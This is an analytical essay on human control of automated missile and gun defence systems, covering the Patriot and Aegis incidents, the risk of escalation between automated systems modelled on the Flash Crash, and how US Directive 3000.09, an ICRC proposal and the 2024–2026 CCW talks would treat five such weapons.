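Bode and Watts object to treating the long use of these systems as evidence that they are acceptable. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined failures involving four, including the systems that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They argue that as aircraft and missiles became faster, armed forces automated one task after another, and operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

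Bode and Watts argue that governments never openly debated whether this was a suitable role for a person. In their view, it became normal through use and had already shaped ideas of appropriate control when the CCW talks began in 2014. They call the result an emerging norm, a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour that can form without anyone stating or defending it. If they are right, a government that cites existing defences as proof of adequate control is using its own past practice as the standard.

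They propose a stricter standard. Operators should understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine reports. According to Hawley, the Patriot crews of 2003 could not meet the last condition because the Army had taught them to trust the software.

Bode and Watts are right that forty years of practice cannot by itself show that the practice is acceptable. Their historical claim is harder to establish, because they chose systems that had failed, which cannot show how often operators exercise control well, and because an unspoken norm leaves little direct evidence. Patriot's history supports this claim, since the Army came to rely on an automatic mode it had first told crews not to use. Aegis supports it less, because a captain must approve the rules and decide when to activate them.

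Defenders of these systems reply that more human involvement can make things worse. One example, from an essay in War on the Rocks, is a ship that must defend itself faster than people can react. According to the essay, human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from other safeguards. The argument is persuasive for a saturation attack, in which a crew that insisted on approving each shot could lose the ship. It does not justify leaving the automatic mode on when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in Iraq.

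Another reply is that people can exercise control before the weapon is switched on. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points to the developers who design a weapon and the planner who authorises it for a particular area. Bode and Watts, however, consider the moment of use decisive. Experience with Aegis and Patriot suggests that earlier control can work if the people exercising it know the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Aegis captains usually know these conditions, but Patriot's engineers could not have foreseen those over Iraq in 2003.

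Scharre and Horowitz argue that a rule that covers weapons in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" almost certainly fails to cover what is new about future autonomous weapons. That may be good advice for treaty drafters, but people did have significant concerns about the existing weapons, and Hawley had put his in writing by 1992.

### Flash war

A flash war is escalation driven by opposing sides' automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour.

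In Scharre's account, investors were already nervous when an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency programs traded 27,000 contracts. The Dow Jones index had fallen by nearly 10% when an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then recovered. Researchers still disagree about the causes, and a London trader later admitted manipulating the same market that day.

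Scharre's smaller example, of two booksellers on Amazon, shows the mechanism more clearly. Each used a program that set its price for the same book based on the other's price. Each day one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival then set its own at 1.270589 times that. Together, the two steps multiplied the price by about 1.268 a day. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 days to reach $23.7 million, the actual peak.

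Similar arithmetic applies to armed forces. Suppose each attack by side A leads side B to launch *b* attacks, and each attack by B leads A to launch *a*. The exchange dies out if *a* × *b* is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, each round is 64% the size of the last. If both are 1.2, the number of attacks per round increases about sixfold in five rounds. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the type of defence matters.

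When a C-RAM gun destroys a mortar bomb or Trophy stops a rocket, the attacker's machines have no new attack to respond to. A version of Trophy that automatically fired back at the launcher would give them one. Aegis and Patriot can hit crewed aircraft, which may give the other side a reason to retaliate. A system authorised to strike launch sites would be riskier still, particularly if the other side's weapons could also respond without human approval.

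The American pilot's attack on a Patriot battery in 2003 was a small example of this kind of reaction, though the pilot and the battery were on the same side. A person, rather than an automated system, fired the shot, and the exchange went no further.

An exchange can pause all the programs trading on it. Rival armed forces have no equivalent. Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". An Aegis officer can lock the ship's own weapons but not the enemy's, so a crew that stops first may be hit.

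Tousley was nevertheless not very worried about a flash war, because missiles, ships and aircraft take time to move. He said even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. This is less reassuring for ships close together, since a supersonic missile can cover 25 km in 28 seconds. The Flash Crash also took about 13 minutes, even though single trades took microseconds, and an automatic safeguard stopped the fall. A few minutes help only if somebody understands the fault and has a way to stop it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes while its engineers tried to halt a faulty program that had no off switch.

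Israel, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey have all shot down drones without starting a wider conflict. Scharre suggests that this was partly because ownership of the airspace was not really in dispute. By contrast, Japan and China both claim the Senkaku Islands. After a Chinese drone flew there in 2013, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war. Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, told Scharre that she worries less about a single weapon than about networks, in which one patrol acting on its permission to defend itself could set off others.

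Scharre bases his flash war argument on markets and border incidents and does not cite a wargame or simulation that sets automated defences against each other. He shows how a flash war could happen, but gives no basis for estimating how likely one is.

### Speed as a reason to delegate other decisions

Some officials apply the argument from speed well beyond missile defence. In 2015 Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told a Senate committee that the Defense Department had 15,000 separate networks and that fixing their weaknesses by hand took months. "The humans should be out of the loop," he said. Scharre agrees that cyber defence needs autonomy, and Tousley named cyberspace and electronic warfare as areas where things could go wrong in milliseconds. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019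 that the speeds involved left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence.

Some decisions come too fast for a person to make in time, but a machine may also make them badly. The answer to Scharre's question about how much damage a failure would do therefore depends on the decision. An administrator can usually reverse a faulty software update, but nobody can undo an attack on another country's power grid.

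Nuclear warning is the extreme case. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a satellite report of five incoming American missiles, and mistakenly reporting an attack could have started a nuclear war. He thought a real first strike would be much larger, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre argues that a machine in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

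Experience with Aegis and Phalanx is also weak evidence about machine learning, because those systems follow rules that people wrote. In 2018, Scharre described images that looked like static to people but which neural networks identified as everyday objects with more than 99% confidence. He called it "extremely irresponsible" to use the networks of that time for autonomous targeting. Image recognition has since improved, but decades of experience with rule-based missile defence cannot show whether it is now reliable enough for targeting.

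Learned and rule-based software share another risk because an armed force installs the same program on many weapons. Hawley told Scharre that a different person in a Patriot operator's place might have judged the situation differently. But if ten ships run the same faulty program and receive the same false signal, all ten may fire.

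## Which defensive systems US policy and treaty proposals would allow

A rule on autonomous weapons can allow missile defences in two ways. It can leave them out of its definition, so that nothing in the rule applies to them, or it can count them as autonomous weapons and permit them, usually on conditions. The choice might make no immediate difference to a Phalanx crew, but it would matter if a navy later bought new software for the gun, cut the crew's training or started using the gun against other kinds of target, because only a covered weapon would have conditions to meet.

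### US Directive 3000.09

US policy covers automated defences and permits them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) prohibits no class of weapon. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks is one of several uses exempt from this senior review, and needs only the ordinary procurement approvals.

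The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version, keeps that exemption and widens it.

| | 2012 exemption | 2023 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except people | Materiel targets |
| What the weapon may protect | Crewed platforms and installations with people | The same, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |
| Where the weapon may be | On board the platform, or defending the installation locally | The same, or elsewhere on a network |
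| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same, but with no such limit when protecting uncrewed vehicles |

The new wording on targets probably changes little, since a crewed aircraft is still an object. The other changes go beyond the practice Scharre defended in *Army of None*, which kept operators physically beside the weapon. With networked defence, the launcher may be far from both the people it protects and its supervisor. An uncrewed boat has nobody on board to save, so the case for letting its gun fire by itself rests on the boat's value. Read literally, the 2023 text would also let that gun engage a slow threat by itself, without senior review, even if a remote operator had time to assess the threat.

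Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The armed services must test them realistically, train their operators and review their legality. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from its operator. The 2023 version also requires officials to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, and commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon in other ways.

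These requirements matter because the exemption seems to cover Patriot as it was used in 2003, to defend troops against missiles under human supervision. Neither version would have required senior officials to review that use. The safeguards would have been testing and training, and Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, faulted the Army's training.

Human Rights Watch has criticised both versions. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the first one in effect a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but a temporary one with loopholes. One loophole let the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review, though not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The word "moratorium" overstated the restriction, because the three officials could approve such a weapon at any time. Human Rights Watch later objected that the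 2023 version binds only the Defense Department and not, for example, the CIA.

A directive is also easy to change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a revision within 90 days, so new exemptions may already have replaced those from 2023.

### Proposals for a ban

Campaigners for a ban have mostly worried about other weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It described Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as steps towards such weapons, but as less dangerous to civilians because they are meant to destroy munitions. It also questioned how well people could supervise these defences.

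Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. The treaty would presumably regulate missile defences rather than prohibit them, unless their operators were found to lack meaningful control. Bode and Watts's criticism of the operator's role is therefore relevant to whether the treaty would permit these systems.

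Scharre considered four options in *Army of None*: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on only those that target people, "rules of the road" for how autonomous weapons behave, and a general principle about human judgement in war. A full ban would have to distinguish supervised defences from unsupervised weapons, and the difference may be only a software setting that inspectors cannot see. He thought the anti-personnel ban more feasible, partly because armed forces have less need for machine speed against people than against missiles. People could also escape a malfunctioning weapon more easily if it attacked only objects, since they could get out of a targeted vehicle, although this would be little help to the crew of an aircraft.

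The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has since proposed something close to Scharre's second option, with a further limit on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, recommends two additions to the draft CCW text:

- A prohibition on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile otherwise represents people.
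- A restriction of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

For the first, the ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also thinks police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

The second addition relies on the distinction in the law of war between objects that are military objectives by nature and those that become so through their location, purpose or use. A missile or a tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus carrying troops is one only through its use, and it may no longer be carrying them by the time a weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants to prevent autonomous weapons from targeting objects whose status can change like this.

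Missile defence fits the proposal well, since an incoming missile has no civilian use. The proposal restricts what a force may set a weapon to attack, but it does not prevent mistaken identity. A crew that allowed its system to engage only enemy military aircraft would comply, but could still mistake an airliner for a fighter and shoot it down.

During the CCW talks, the Holy See proposed a stricter ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that could be expected to kill civilians as a side effect. The second part could apply to a missile defence over a city if its operators expected falling debris to kill someone, even if the alternative was to let the missile through. The ICRC's proposal avoids this problem because it concerns the target and leaves harm to bystanders to the existing law on proportionality.

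### The CCW talks

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. Another clause allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, but doesn't list any.

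An excluded system would be exempt from the rest of the draft's conditions. These would require states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. Most navies could probably meet these conditions easily for Phalanx. But training and automation bias were the main human problems with Patriot in 2003, so an exclusion would remove those two conditions from a type of weapon whose record shows why they are needed.

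#### Who wanted an exclusion

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the debate on the morning of 31 August, records no delegation asking to exempt systems simply because they are defensive. Norway said that some delegations, which it did not name, wanted to avoid covering existing, largely uncontroversial systems, and it gave close-in weapon systems and certain fire-and-forget munitions as examples. China came closest to taking that position openly, arguing that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time or that international law already regulates.

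Other proposals could have had a similar effect without mentioning defence. China wanted the text to describe these weapons as designed to kill people, which would arguably have excluded a C-RAM gun, since it was designed to destroy mortar bombs. Russia wanted the definition to require "causing death to a person", and objected that the existing wording also covered attacks on inanimate infrastructure. India and Israel preferred "designed to" over "can". Israel argued that design shows a weapon's intended use and that other CCW rules already define weapons this way. Both countries, like the United States, also wanted to add "with lethal force". According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea supported either that addition or Russia's wording. It argued that both would leave intact a separate clause under which a weapon used only to damage objects still counts. On that reading, "with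 lethal force" would not have exempted Phalanx, because its shells can kill.

None of these states said it was trying to protect its missile defences, and the proposals had other purposes too. India, for example, was worried about restrictions on civilian technology.

Norway objected that design intent is hard to prove, since most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that users can put to different purposes. It also pointed out that under Russia's wording, nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until it had been fired. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons has the same problem. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, which leaves out white phosphorus shells designed to make smoke, although they also cause severe burns.

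The more basic disagreement was over how much a definition decides. France, Pakistan and Chile stressed that covering a weapon does not prohibit it. Norway thought including close-in weapons would do no harm because they raise no particular concerns about human control. It also thought states could narrow a broad definition later more easily than they could widen a narrow one. Norway is right that coverage is not a ban, but the accident record does not support such a favourable view of close-in weapons. A cautious government might still prefer to exclude them, since it cannot know what conditions a later treaty will place on the weapons it covers.

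#### What the group agreed

On 4 September the group kept the defences within the definition for now. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the group's understanding that the characterization in paragraph 25 depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

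One exclusion survived, and it puts a system outside the characterization when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target or "specific group of targets" themselves. Pakistan had warned that this could nullify the rule if a "group" could mean anything that matched a description. The chair's understanding mostly resolves this problem by counting a particular formation that the personnel have identified as a specific group, but not a category within which the system picks its own targets.

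Phalanx in automatic mode is covered because it picks its own targets from a category, fast objects on course to hit the ship. If a crew saw four missiles coming and then switched the gun to automatic, it might dispute this by saying that the crew had chosen those missiles as a specific group, but a crew that left the gun in automatic all night could not.

Paragraph 25(c), which succeeded the December clause on exclusions, left open whether any types of system would be excluded. By 31 August the draft allowed types to be included later as well as excluded, and Italy proposed leaving any exclusion of specific weapons to future negotiations. On the last day Türkiye cited 25(c) as making the characterization "without prejudice to future understandings". Türkiye also recorded its view that another paragraph, on human control, does not rule out autonomous self-protection within limits that a person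 has authorised in advance. This was the clearest request to allow defensive autonomy, and it concerned the conditions on weapons covered by the definition, not the definition itself.

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that night. The report creates no binding rules, and the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterization. At a preparatory meeting later in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. The earlier drafts therefore don't reliably show which conditions remain in the final report.

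States then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The review conference in November kept Schialer's end date but did not adopt his treaty mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

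### Five cases

The table shows how the 2023 directive, the ICRC's August proposal and the CCW characterization would apply to five weapons, assuming each is in a mode where it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator supervises.

| Case | 2023 US directive | ICRC proposal | CCW characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile | Exempt from senior review | Allowed | Covered |
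| Trophy against a rocket | Exempt, if the crew counts as supervising | Allowed | Covered |
| Patriot against a crewed aircraft | Exempt only in local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack | Allowed against military aircraft | Covered |
| Automatic gun against drones | Exempt when defending a base, ship or vehicle | Allowed against military drones; unclear for converted civilian ones | Covered |
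| Sentry gun against people | Needs senior approval twice | Prohibited | Covered |

The last column is the same in every row because the characterization only determines which weapons the talks cover. Any difference in treatment would have to come from the conditions in a later agreement.

Trophy is a doubtful case under the directive because the exemption requires an operator to supervise the weapon, and Trophy's crew cannot veto a shot. It probably qualifies under the Defense Department's loose definition of supervision, but it would fail Heyns's stricter test.

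Whether Patriot fits the exemption depends on how it is used. A battery protecting an airfield from an incoming strike fits, but one that automatically engages any hostile aircraft across a wide region is harder to describe as local defence. The CCW text raises a different problem, because Patriot also has modes in which an operator approves each shot. The text may still cover a battery in those modes because the battery keeps its automatic capability, or it may not, because an operator who picks out one aircraft has chosen a specific target. The second reading seems better for that attack, though the rules would then start or stop applying to the same battery whenever its crew changed mode.

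Drones are the hardest case for the ICRC's proposal. A purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military objective only through its use, like the bus with troops on board. A gun that relies on trajectory and speed could not distinguish that quadcopter from one carrying a journalist's camera. A strict reading of the proposal would stop a base from using an automatic gun against some of the drones most likely to attack it. Treating any armed drone as military by nature would avoid this, but the gun would still need a way to detect which drones were armed.

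The three texts differ most over the sentry gun. The ICRC would prohibit it. The directive would allow it if three officials approved it. Their approval would not be needed if the gun had no autonomous mode and a soldier had to authorise each shot.
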